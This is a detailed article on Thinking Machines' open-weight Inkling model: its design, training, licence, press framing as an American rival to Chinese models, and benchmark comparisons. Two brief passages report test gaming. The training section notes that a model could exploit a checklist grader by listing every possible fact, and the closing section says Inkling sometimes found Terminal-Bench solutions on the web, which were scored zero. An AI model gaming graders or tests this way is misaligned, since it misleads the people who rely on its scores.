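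Comparing queries with keys doesn't by itself reveal word order, so most current models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Inkling instead learns a position bias, which raises or lowers each comparison by an amount that depends on the token's content and the distance between the two tokens. Thinking Machines Lab says this performed better than rotation and worked better on longer texts. Raschka, who read the model's configuration files, found that the bias extends only 1,024 tokens back, even in the layers that have access to all the preceding text. Those layers can still use text from farther back, but without an explicit signal of how far away it is.

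The other unusual feature is the short convolution, a simple operation that blends each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. Every layer has four. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) suggests that convolutions handle local patterns, such as neighbouring words, so that attention and the experts can do other work. This sounds plausible, but Thinking Machines didn't publish a comparison with the same model minus the convolutions, and Raschka concludes that nobody outside the company can tell how much they contribute.

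### Images and sound

Many models that read images have a separate network, called an encoder, that processes the picture before the language model does. The encoder in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has around 425 million parameters. Inkling has only a light conversion step. It cuts an image into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, and a four-layer network turns each square into the same kind of list of numbers that represents a word. For sound, Inkling measures how strong each band of pitch is in every tenth of a second and converts those measurements in a similar way. The main model then processes text, images and sound together.

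Thinking Machines had a particular reason to want this. In May 2026 it previewed what it calls interaction models, which talk with a user by voice and video in real time, and it designed Inkling to do the slower reasoning behind them. Inkling produces only text. Its training data included video, so some reports said it also reasons over video, but the model card lists only text, images and audio as inputs. Hugging Face expects video to be useful after fine-tuning but hasn't tested how well Inkling handles it without fine-tuning.

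### Training and adjustable effort

Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). NVIDIA used 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra. By a common rule of thumb, training on these tokens takes six operations per active parameter per token. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 1.7 times the figure for Ultra. Inkling was a big investment for a company of 200 people, and it ran on NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which were among the most advanced available.

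Post-training began with examples written by other models, including Kimi K2.5. Most of the computing in post-training then went into reinforcement learning on tasks created by people or AI. The model made more than 30 million attempts at problems in mathematics, coding, tool use, vision, audio and other areas. Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reports that the model's score on a set of reasoning tests kept out of the training rose from 0.264 to 0.356 over this stage. Each tenfold increase in attempts raised the score by about the same amount, so each further gain took more attempts than the last.

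For long factual answers, two automated graders set the reward. One checked the answer against a list of points a good answer should contain. A model can exploit this by including every fact that might be on the list, so a second grader searched the web and penalised unsupported claims. On short factual questions, the model earned a reward for answering only if it was likely to be right, which taught it to say "I don't know" otherwise.

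Reinforcement learning also produced the effort setting. During training, a message specified how much effort the model should use, and each token it wrote reduced its reward. Thinking Machines varied the message and the per-token penalty together, so the model learned to be brief when the penalty was high and to reason at length when it was low. A developer can now choose the effort level for each request instead of switching between models. As a side effect, the penalty made the model's written reasoning clipped and ungrammatical. For example, "We need to understand" became "We need determine". The final answers kept their normal grammar.

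A higher effort setting doesn't always produce a longer or better answer. Hugging Face tested Inkling on five image questions at different settings. A bar exam question took 1,117 tokens at medium effort, 2,137 at high and 1,676 at maximum. Inkling got a question about an infographic wrong at medium, answered it correctly at high, and exceeded the 6,000-token limit at maximum. The sample is small, but the results suggest that developers should try several settings before paying for the highest.

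### Who can run it

Inkling's 975 billion parameters take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each. Thinking Machines asks for at least 2 terabytes of memory on AI chips, which means eight of NVIDIA's B300s or 16 of the older H200s. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a user would have to link two of the usual eight-chip servers. Inkling takes up nearly a third more memory than GLM-5.2, which needs about 1.49 terabytes in the same format, though the two models do almost the same amount of computing per token.

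Thinking Machines also published a compressed version that stores most numbers in four bits, or half a byte. At that size, the parameters alone would take about 490 gigabytes. The company asks for 600, presumably because the format needs extra scaling numbers, some parts keep their full precision, and running the model takes extra memory. Four B300s or eight H200s can run it.

A company or well-equipped university lab with one high-end AI server can therefore run a compressed version of Inkling on its own premises. Everyone else could use Inkling at launch through Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten, as well as Tinker. The software company Unsloth has compressed the model much further, to about one bit per parameter in places. That version is about 270 gigabytes, which is 86% smaller than the original but still far too large for an ordinary laptop. By one measure, it keeps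 only about 74% of the original's accuracy.

### What was Chinese in it

Thinking Machines names two Chinese models in its announcement. It says that Inkling's mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3", and that post-training began with output from open models, including Kimi K2.5. The *Financial Times* reported both points on the day of the release, and Dong relayed them to Chinese readers under a headline about borrowing from DeepSeek.

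DeepSeek published V3's design at the end of 2024, and other labs have used it widely. Glenn Lockwood's notes on *Kimi K2.5* describe the model as "DeepSeek-V3-like", and Arcee used a DeepSeek design for Trinity Large. The similarity is clear from the models' basic dimensions.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 975 billion |
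| Active parameters | 37 billion | 33 billion | 41 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| Experts to choose from, per layer | 256 | 384 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Inkling's router also scores and balances experts in the way DeepSeek introduced with V3. Its attention differs from DeepSeek's, which compresses the keys it stores and uses the standard rotation for position, while Inkling has its 512-token windows, learned position bias and convolutions. Thinking Machines took from DeepSeek a published method for one part of the model, though that part contains nearly all the parameters. Researchers publish such methods for others to use, and DeepSeek's own work builds on the transformer, the general design that Google researchers published in 2017. This does not seem a worrying dependence on China, since American labs could go on using the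 design if DeepSeek disappeared.

Kimi K2.5 contributed more directly. Moonshot had released the model's weights, so Thinking Machines could generate as many answers with it as it liked. It then trained Inkling to reproduce answers from Kimi and other open models token by token, a technique called distillation. Distillation is useful at the start of post-training because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that a model already achieves some of the time. After its initial training, a model can continue a text, but it seldom works through a problem in an orderly way or calls a tool in the right format. Training on good examples quickly makes some of its attempts succeed.

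Thinking Machines Lab says this step took only a small fraction of the computing for post-training. That is probably true, but imitating good examples can shape how a model reasons even when it takes little computing, so the small fraction doesn't show how much Inkling gained from Kimi. The starting score of 0.264 doesn't show it either, because it was measured after the imitation step. An outsider would need the score from before that step, or from a run without Kimi's data, and the company has published neither. It also hasn't named the other models or said how many of the examples came from Kimi.

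Examples from a Chinese model might also pass on its tendency to avoid politically sensitive subjects. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to answer directly on topics that may be censored, and the coding company Cognition tested the result.

The Next Web described the use of other models' data as cutting corners, and *Thinking Machines Launches Inkling* called distillation a controversial practice. Most of that controversy, including American accusations against Chinese labs, concerns closed models, whose makers forbid customers to train competitors on their output. Moonshot, however, gave Kimi K2.5 away, saying it hoped to help future research and real-world applications (Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5*), and Thinking Machines disclosed what it had done. The fair, narrower criticism is that a model presented as an alternative to Chinese AI got its initial training in reasoning partly from Chinese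 AI.

Inkling contains no Chinese weights, unlike Cursor's Composer 2, which is Kimi K2.5 with further training. Thinking Machines says it trained Inkling from scratch, and the published files support this. Kimi has 61 layers and 384 experts in each expert layer, while Inkling has 66 layers and 256 experts, so Kimi's weights wouldn't fit into Inkling. This matters to customers who worry about hidden behaviour in a Chinese model. Training a new model to imitate a selection of another model's answers can pass on some of that model's habits, but a company can read and filter the answers first, which nobody can yet do reliably with a trillion weights.

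Thinking Machines has said that its next model's post-training will be fully self-contained, with no data from competitors' models. That should be feasible, because Inkling can now write the kind of starting examples that Kimi wrote for it. If the company uses Inkling this way, the new model will still learn indirectly from Kimi, through Inkling. Inkling-Small won't show whether the company has kept its promise, since it shares Inkling's post-training.

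### The licence, and what the company kept back

The model card gives the licence as Apache 2.0, the same as for Trinity and Gemma 4. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds a long list of prohibited uses and states that anyone who downloads the weights agrees to the policy. Besides the expected bans, such as those on weapons and child abuse, the list includes some that could affect ordinary businesses. A firm that let Inkling reject job applicants automatically would break the policy, although the Apache licence has no such rule. Thinking Machines can also change the policy at any time.

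Hugging Face user xlr8harder objected by posting a separate copy of the weights under the Apache licence alone. In the copy's description, titled *Inkling*, xlr8harder argues that the policy isn't part of the licence and so doesn't bind people who get the model there, and notes that the original download had no licence file at the time. Whoever is right, a cautious company's lawyers now have to read both the licence and the policy. Nathan Lambert had credited Chinese labs with gaining users by avoiding that problem.

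Thinking Machines did not release its training data or source code. The model card says the data came from public sources, third parties and AI generation, which would describe almost any large model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, which covers the company's general practices, puts the amount at "trillions of tokens". NVIDIA's listing of the model, *Inkling* (2026), gives the amounts of text, images, audio and video as "Undisclosed". The model card also doesn't give Inkling's knowledge cutoff date.

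Willison (2026) liked the release and its licence, but wrote in *Inkling* that the data page had "almost nothing of interest in it" and that the model card was much shorter than he expected from an American lab. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does can learn much more from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has published training data, than from Inkling, though both count as open-weight models.

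### Earning money from a free model

Thinking Machines gives away Inkling's weights and charges for Tinker, where customers can fine-tune Inkling and run the results. It offered Inkling on Tinker at half price for a limited time. The company says Inkling isn't the strongest model available and recommends it as a starting point for customisation. As a demonstration, it had Inkling use Tinker to fine-tune itself to write without the letter "e". Inkling wrote the practice examples and a scoring rule that gave ten points to an answer with no "e" and zero to any other. The process took about 27 minutes.

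Thinking Machines, like Jinhui Yuan of SiliconFlow, is betting that companies will pay for a model tuned to their own work. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, says the cost of switching grows with every customisation a company builds on a model. That is a good reason for Thinking Machines to give Inkling away, since customers who start with it may keep coming back to Tinker.

Customers don't have to use Tinker to fine-tune Inkling, though. Any cloud company can offer that service, and Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI already sell ways to customise models. Thinking Machines' advantage would have to come from Tinker being better or cheaper, or from knowing its own model best.

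Tinker also earns money when a customer picks a Chinese model, as Bridgewater did. So Thinking Machines can do well even if Inkling loses to Qwen or Kimi, much as NVIDIA profits from chips that run GLM-5.2. Having its own model still gives the company some protection, because a service that customises other companies' open models would be in trouble if those companies stopped publishing them. MiniMax and Z.ai had already begun to hold some things back.

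The same uncertainty applies to Thinking Machines. It released the weights of Inkling-Small under the same licence on 30 July, but Axios warns that its later models won't necessarily be open. Murati was at OpenAI in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Axios suggests that she may again decide case by case whether to release a model's weights.

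## How the press cast Inkling as an American challenge, and who disagreed

Thinking Machines introduced Inkling as a model that companies could adapt to their own work, but several news organisations presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Within three weeks, commentators had also described it as a more expensive substitute for the Chinese models it drew on, and as another open model in a contest between open and closed AI.

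### The launch coverage

In a Bloomberg story that *Fortune* ran on 15 July, Ghaffary wrote that Thinking Machines "could be filling a void in the US market", because American companies seemed to lag behind Chinese developers in releasing competitive open models. Ghaffary named no Chinese lab and didn't say that Inkling was as good as the Chinese models. *Fortune*'s short description of the page for search results was bolder and referred to challenging China's lead in freely available AI.

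Cai made the comparison more directly in Reuters, writing that Inkling could serve as "one of the few alternatives" to popular Chinese models and citing Meta's retreat as a reason there were so few. Cai also reported that other models still outperformed Inkling overall.

Bloomberg and Reuters both supply stories to other outlets. *Fortune* ran the Inkling story from one of them, and a local radio station's website ran the story from the other, so some of the outlets that described Inkling as an American alternative were republishing another outlet's description.

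In Taiwan, TechNews' *Thinking Machines 首款開放權重模型發表，制衡中國模型擴張* (2026) presented Inkling as a counterweight to the expansion of Chinese models. Mitch Ashley of The Futurum Group said the open-weight market had been "a Chinese story for over a year" and that Inkling gave Western companies a credible alternative. On release day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026), but Inkling leads only if the ranking leaves out Chinese models.

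The newsletter mtslive gave the most enthusiastic version of this story, and also the most self-aware. *Thinky's Twinky Inkling* greeted the release with "USA! USA!", admired the publicity campaign, and suggested that people were praising Inkling less for its ability than "because of what it represents".

Other reporters set Inkling against different rivals. Axios described it as a bet that companies want AI they can customise, and treated the training data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as an intriguing detail. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, contrasted the model with the flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Phoenix Tech, a Chinese site that summarised the *Wall Street Journal*'s story, the newspaper reported that Murati hoped customisable models would narrow the gap with OpenAI, her former employer, and other leading labs. The *Financial Times*, in Dong's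 account, emphasised what Inkling owed to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the model an awkward fit for a story about America against China.

### *Fortune* and the role of challenger

The *Fortune* articles that do name Chinese labs are about those labs and don't mention Inkling. Gordon's feature of 26 July, published 11 days after Inkling came out, lists Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as the Chinese companies behind six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter at one point that month. Two days later, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) covered Washington's alarm over Moonshot's new Kimi K3, and mentioned Thinking Machines only because its co-founder Lilian Weng was leaving for health reasons.

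In October *Fortune* presented Reflection AI, a New York company, as another American challenger. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) ran under a headline asking whether the model could be America's best chance to compete with China. The next day, *The U.S. has a new horse in the race* (Nusca, 2026) introduced the same news with the line "Reflection AI takes on China". Arcee had made a similar pitch for Trinity in April. Editors evidently wanted an American challenger to write about, and each new large model from an American startup was a candidate, so the label is poor evidence about any one model, including Inkling.

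### The company's own account

Thinking Machines Lab, which describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment", did not claim to beat China. In the launch announcement, it called Inkling "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as "a good open-weights base for customization" because it handles images and sound, reasons efficiently, and is available on Tinker.

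Thinking Machines compared Inkling with Chinese models, as any maker of a large open model had to. The announcement's main chart shows Inkling beside Z.ai's GLM-5.2, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and two closed American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But the company used the chart to argue that Inkling was good at many things, and didn't group the models by country.

A week before the launch, Thinking Machines published a manifesto containing the line "We believe in keeping the weirdness alive", which Constantin quotes. In another passage, which Dong relays in Chinese, the company complained that developers train most AI tools in a handful of places and then freeze them, so users have little say in how they turn out. It wanted AI to be as varied and widely distributed as people are. The complaint seems aimed at the big closed labs, and the leading closed labs were American.

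The Bloomberg story quotes Murati only from an interview the month before, about the company's voice and video models. Neither she nor any colleague spoke of a contest with China in the launch stories by Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios. The closest comment came from an investor, Anjney Midha, whom Nolan had quoted nine months earlier predicting a wave of open-weight models "from American labs".

This silence is only modest evidence about what the company wanted, because a startup can benefit from a patriotic story that others tell. Thinking Machines also had reasons not to tell it, since it earned money from customers who fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen, and it had trained Inkling partly on Kimi's answers.

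### An option for those who can't use Chinese models

The best argument for calling Inkling an American alternative is that some companies can't use Chinese models, or fear that they soon won't be able to. For them, a somewhat weaker American model may be the best available.

The fear was reasonable. Gordon reports that Congress was looking into the use of Chinese models by Airbnb and by Cursor, the maker of the coding model Composer 2. Airbnb responded that it used only "a limited number" of them, all open-source and run by approved American providers. It attracted an inquiry even though it could hardly have used them more carefully. By late July the Trump administration was also considering a ban. A bank or defence supplier that picked Inkling would avoid questions about using Chinese models.

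mtslive suggests that if every Chinese open model disappeared, fine-tuned American ones could still beat closed models on specific tasks. The United States might therefore also value Inkling as insurance, even if few companies used it while Chinese models remained available.

Many American developers didn't share the worry. In an Associated Press story that *Fortune* carried, *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said he used Kimi K3 for many of his daily activities. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. Gordon reports that Chinese models accounted for 57% of US firms' tokens on OpenRouter in one week of July. In August, Nolan reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win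 over U.S. businesses* (2026) that new spending data also suggested US businesses were turning to Chinese models.

These examples are evidence against the idea that American businesses in general were waiting for an American model. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower claim, because they describe people who were free to use Chinese models. Such figures don't capture unmet demand at an agency that forbids them.

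Inkling's DeepSeek-style expert layers are a bigger difficulty. Some large organisations had told Arcee that they ruled out Chinese architectures, and that rule, taken literally, would exclude Inkling too.

If this view of Inkling is right, its customers should include government agencies, regulated firms, and companies that dropped Qwen or Kimi after a political scare. Reflection AI had deals with several US government agencies by the time it unveiled Beam, its first open model, which shows that such customers exist and that Thinking Machines had to compete for them.

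### A base for other companies' models

Axios gives the clearest argument that Inkling's rank hardly matters. Thinking Machines was betting that businesses "ultimately care less about the smartest general-purpose model" than about one they can make their own. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had recently complained on CNBC that the closed labs' tools cost too much and left customers unsure about their intellectual property. A company with those complaints cares most about control, and a slightly higher benchmark score may not change its mind.

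Fine-tuning can also change how models rank. If models learn most of what a job requires from the customer's own data, two that started with different abilities may end up performing similarly, and the customer can then choose between them on cost, speed and the ability to process images or speech. Bridgewater's fine-tuned model beat the top closed models on Bridgewater's own financial tests, which shows that further training can overcome a lower starting point.

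IBM's *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* also presents Inkling as a model for developers to adapt, and quotes IBM engineer Chris Hay as saying, "I've played with it. It's pretty good." IBM sells its own Granite models on similar grounds, so its sympathy for this view isn't surprising.

Bridgewater fine-tuned Qwen, so its result reflects well on Tinker and open models but gives no reason to start from Inkling in particular. As mtslive points out, nobody yet had a benchmark for how well a model responds to further training, so a model with average scores might still be an excellent base. Even so, the newsletter saw "a strong case for starting with GLM 5.2" for anyone building a custom model the next day, because GLM-5.2 wrote considerably better code.

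Inkling's ability to interpret images gave it an advantage over GLM-5.2, but the advantage may not last. Harry Partridge of the hosting company Baseten had already run an experiment that gave GLM-5.2 some vision through extra training.

Fine-tuning Inkling, GLM-5.2 and Qwen on the same data and budget, for a range of real business tasks, could settle much of this disagreement. If the models' ranking on general benchmarks didn't predict their ranking after fine-tuning, Thinking Machines would be right that benchmark rank matters little. If GLM-5.2 stayed ahead, customers without a political reason to avoid it would have little reason to pick Inkling for text work. Thinking Machines also has its own evidence, because it knows which of the available models Tinker's customers choose.

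### A pricier substitute

Zimubang's *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业* (2026), whose title means that American models have begun copying China's homework, calls Inkling a *guìtì* (贵替), or pricier substitute, a play on the usual Chinese term for a cheaper one. Zimubang argues that Thinking Machines borrowed from DeepSeek and Kimi and ended up with a model that trailed Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 on several tests and cost more to use. Zimubang concedes that the price comparison is rough, because Tinker is a service for training models as well as running them.

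The article is fairer about the borrowing than its headline. Zimubang rejects the idea that China must be ahead because Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, built on a Chinese design. She couldn't take OpenAI's secret methods with her, while DeepSeek had published its own for anyone to use. But Zimubang is puzzled that a company with $2 billion, a staff full of OpenAI veterans and NVIDIA's latest systems couldn't outdo the models it had learned from.

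Its answer is that Murati probably never needed to. As Washington made Chinese models riskier to use, a model that was merely good enough could sell on what Zimubang calls compliance certainty. Admirers of an American alternative expect the same customers to buy Inkling, but the two sides disagree about whether that is good for the United States. Zimubang thinks it isn't, because companies elsewhere can still build on the strongest and cheapest open models, while American companies pay more for a weaker base that makes all the products they build on it weaker.

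The economic argument is convincing, at least for companies that feel they have no choice, but the claim about Murati's intentions is much less so. A 17-month-old company's first model might trail its rivals simply because it is the first. Axios also reports that Thinking Machines was already training more powerful successors, which it would have less need to do if it had settled for "good enough."

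Some Chinese commentary was more favourable. Weijin Research (2026), in *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, says the borrowing helped the company move fast. It thinks the company was trying to match Chinese models by making Inkling more factual, safer and easier to customise, which would give Inkling an appeal beyond being American.

Zimubang's view would gain support if customers paid more for Inkling than for a Chinese model that did better on their own tasks, or if use of Inkling jumped after a new restriction even though the model hadn't changed. It would also gain support if customers suddenly left for the next, better American open model, because that would suggest they had never much wanted Inkling itself.

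### Open against closed

Grace Shao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, and Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at Stanford, rejected the idea of a national contest altogether. In *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (2026), they wrote that "the true race is really between open and closed". They don't discuss Inkling, but their argument applies to it. When an American company runs a Chinese model on its own machines or through an American host, its data stay in the country, and the host, if there is one, earns the fee. The losers are companies that charge a premium for closed models, and they lose the same sale whether the customer switches to Kimi or to Inkling.

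The investor Tomasz Tunguz explicitly groups Inkling with open models, listing it alongside Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. His list is a little careless, since it also includes Meta's Muse Spark, which was closed. Thinking Machines' own business better supports the grouping, because Tinker can profit from a customer who prefers Qwen but not from one who stays with Claude.

Some opponents of open models also distinguish between open and closed models rather than between countries. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warning that the dominance of open weights might end in "full AI communism". Kimi K3 prompted the warning, but Ball's objection to open weights applies equally to a model from San Francisco. He wasn't stating a fixed company position, though, and within days OpenAI had signed an open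 letter in favour of open weights.

Government policy is the main reason to doubt that nationality has stopped mattering. The ban under discussion in Washington would have applied to Chinese open models but not American ones, so it would have covered Kimi and not Inkling, however similar their licences and designs. Part of Shao and Graylin's argument is that the two countries should cooperate on open models.

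The most useful evidence of what Inkling competed with would be the models its users had been using before. If most of them had been paying OpenAI or Anthropic, Inkling was mainly competing with closed models, as Shao and Graylin's argument implies. The reporters who presented it as a rival to Chinese models were right if most of its users had been running Qwen, Kimi or GLM.

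## How Inkling measured against Chinese and American models at release

Inkling was the best American open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on release day, but models from five Chinese companies scored higher. It scored 41, three points more than NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous American leader, and ten fewer than Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

| Model | Maker | Weights | Score |
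|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | closed | 55 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | open | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | closed | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax (China) | open | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | open | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | open | 43 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | open | 42 |
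| **Inkling** | Thinking Machines (US) | open | **41** |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA (US) | open | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | open | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | open | 24 |

These scores are all from version 4.1 of the index. The scores for the Chinese and closed models date from mid-June, and OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by the time Inkling launched. Inkling scored 12 in November on a later version of the index with different tests, according to Artificial Analysis.

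Inkling's closest match among Z.ai's models was GLM-5.1, which GLM-5.2 had replaced. Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.1 11 points below GLM-5.2, which puts it at 40, and it produced about as much text per task as Inkling.

The three-point lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra is also modest for a model with nearly twice as many parameters and about 1.7 times the training computation. Inkling-Small's results suggest that the extra size helped little. *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the smaller model scored 40 with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. In the preview results that Thinking Machines Lab published at launch, the two models scored almost the same on academic questions and software repair. Inkling was clearly better at command-line work (63.8% against 52.7%) and answered more than twice as many short factual questions correctly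 (43.9% against 20.9%).

Thinking Machines attributes the small model's results to better training data and an improved method for the initial training. If that is right, a full-size model trained the same way should score above 41. That account also supports the charitable explanation that Inkling trailed the best Chinese models because it was the company's first attempt.

### Results by task

Thinking Machines published Inkling's results on about 20 tests next to those of eight rivals, five open and three closed. The table shows results for six of the tests that involve work or hard questions. Its last column gives the highest score among the three closed models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

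| Test | What the model has to do | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert academic questions without tools | 29.7% | 40.1% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 26.6% | 53.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix bugs and add features in real software projects | 54.3% | 62.1% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 46.4% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete jobs at a computer's command line | 63.8% | 82.7% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 89.5% |
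| MCP Atlas | Choose and use the right software tools for a request | 74.1% | 77.8% | 68.1% | 73.2% | 44.7% | 83.3% |
| GDPval-AA | Produce realistic office work (a rating, not a percentage) | 1238 | 1514 | 1190 | 1307 | 1164 | 1760 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Resolve a bank customer's case | 23.7% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 25.8% | 13.8% | 33.0% |

GLM-5.2 was ahead on all six. Inkling beat it on only two of the 14 non-safety tests in the launch results that both models took. One was SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions (43.9% against 38.1%). The other was IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions (79.8% against 73.3%). Artificial Analysis had dropped IFBench from its index a month earlier because it no longer separated the leading models well, so that win means less than the gap suggests.

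About four points of GLM-5.2's ten-point lead came from Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which have published weights of 16% and 12% in the index. GDPval-AA probably accounted for much of the rest, since it has the largest weight, 20%, and GLM-5.2 was far ahead on it.

GDPval-AA uses tasks from a collection that covers 44 occupations. According to Artificial Analysis, models produce documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets like those that people in finance, health care and law make at work. If the ratings follow the usual chess formula, GLM-5.2's 276-point lead over Inkling means that an AI judge would prefer GLM-5.2's work about 83% of the time. Inkling's 48-point lead over Kimi K2.6 means that the judge would prefer Inkling's work about 57% of the time, a real advantage but one that a user might not notice.

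Inkling beat Kimi K2.6 on seven of 18 tests, including the office work, banking and MCP Atlas tests. Two of the seven wins, on competition mathematics and on academic questions in many languages, were by less than a point. Kimi did better on academic questions in English, all three coding tests, finding obscure information on the web (83.2% against 77.1%), and reading images. A company could reasonably have picked Inkling for office tasks that require tools, but Kimi would have been the better choice for programming.

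Artificial Analysis wrote that Inkling "stands out on agentic performance", citing its wins over Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the office and banking tests. But V4 Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models. The larger one, V4 Pro, beat Inkling on both tests and won 11 of 15 comparisons overall, several of them narrowly.

Inkling beat Kimi K2.5, whose answers Thinking Machines had used to start Inkling's post-training, on 15 of 18 tests. The difference was largest in agent work, where Inkling scored 1238 to Kimi K2.5's 1009 on GDPval-AA and 63.8% to 51.3% on Terminal-Bench. Imitation alone is unlikely to have produced that lead, so most of it probably came from the later reinforcement learning or from Inkling's other training data. However, Moonshot had already released Kimi K2.5's successor, K2.6, in April, three months before Inkling came out.

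Inkling had little competition among American open models. It beat NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 13 of 14 tests, losing only on IFBench. On MCP Atlas, Inkling scored 74.1% and Nemotron 44.7%.

In the launch results, excluding safety tests, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat Inkling on every benchmark they were tested on except IFBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.0%, nearly 26 points more than Inkling. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a more even match. It scored far higher than Inkling on factual knowledge and also did better on science, but Inkling beat it on office work (1238 against 962) and banking, and the two were level on SWE-Bench Pro.

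On Design Arena, people compare two web apps built by different models, without knowing which model built which, and choose the one they prefer. Thinking Machines says Inkling ranked among the strongest open-weight models there. The company also published examples of Inkling's work, including a multiplayer snake game that Inkling refined over 40 rounds of criticism from OpenAI's Codex. Because the company chose these examples, they show only that Inkling can do such work at least once, though many models could not have stayed on task for 40 rounds a year earlier.

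### Image and audio tests

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra have no scores on these tests, so the comparison uses other models. Of the two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, Qwen3-Omni is open and much smaller than Inkling, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is closed.

| Test | What the model has to do | Inkling | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
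| MMMU Pro | Answer college-level questions that include images | 73.5% | 79.0% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 82.0% |
| CharXiv | Reason about charts from scientific papers | 78.1% | 80.4% | 61.1% | 72.5% | 80.2% |
| Audio MC | Keep track of a spoken conversation | 56.6% | – | 24.3% | 37.6% | 66.8% |
| MMAU | Answer questions about speech, sounds and music | 77.2% | – | 77.5% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| VoiceBench | Respond to spoken questions and instructions | 91.4% | – | 88.8% | 92.4% | 94.3% |

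Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Inkling on both image tests, and its lead on charts grew when the models could use Python to zoom and crop (86.7% against 82.0%). It also scored two points higher on the Intelligence Index. By these scores, the Chinese model was the better choice for developers who needed images but not sound.

Inkling could take in audio, which the large Chinese open models could not. Hugging Face calls it the first open model of around a trillion parameters to accept text, images and audio and to handle a million tokens. Its Audio MC score was more than double that of Qwen3-Omni, a much smaller model, but Qwen3-Omni was marginally ahead on MMAU. This suggests that recognising what is in a recording doesn't require a huge model, and that size helps once the model has to reason about the audio.

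Hugging Face's own trial fits that reading. Its staff gave Inkling six recordings, some in Russian and Chinese and some containing logic puzzles. Inkling failed only one, a puzzle at the lowest effort setting, and solved it when allowed to think longer. The testers concluded that effort "helps reasoning and not hearing". The sample is too small to compare Inkling with other models.

### Test conditions

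Artificial Analysis supplied some of the scores in Thinking Machines' results, including those for Humanity's Last Exam, GDPval-AA, the banking cases and MMMU Pro. These scores are the safest to compare because one outside firm tested all the models. They include the office work and banking scores on which Inkling beat Kimi K2.6.

The coding scores are less reliable. An agent model works inside a harness, a program that gives it the task, runs its commands and shows it the results, and a better harness can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Thinking Machines ran Inkling on Terminal-Bench in its own harness, but for other models it used the scores their makers reported wherever it could. Differences in testing can change a score by several points. GLM-5.2 has 82.7% on Terminal-Bench in Thinking Machines' results, but it got 78% when Artificial Analysis ran version 2.1 of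 the test in June.

These differences did not clearly favor Inkling. Rival companies also had reason to report their best results. On the older SWE-Bench Verified test, Thinking Machines gave Inkling a harness with only a command line. The company also gave a zero to a small number of Terminal-Bench attempts in which Inkling had found the solution on the web.

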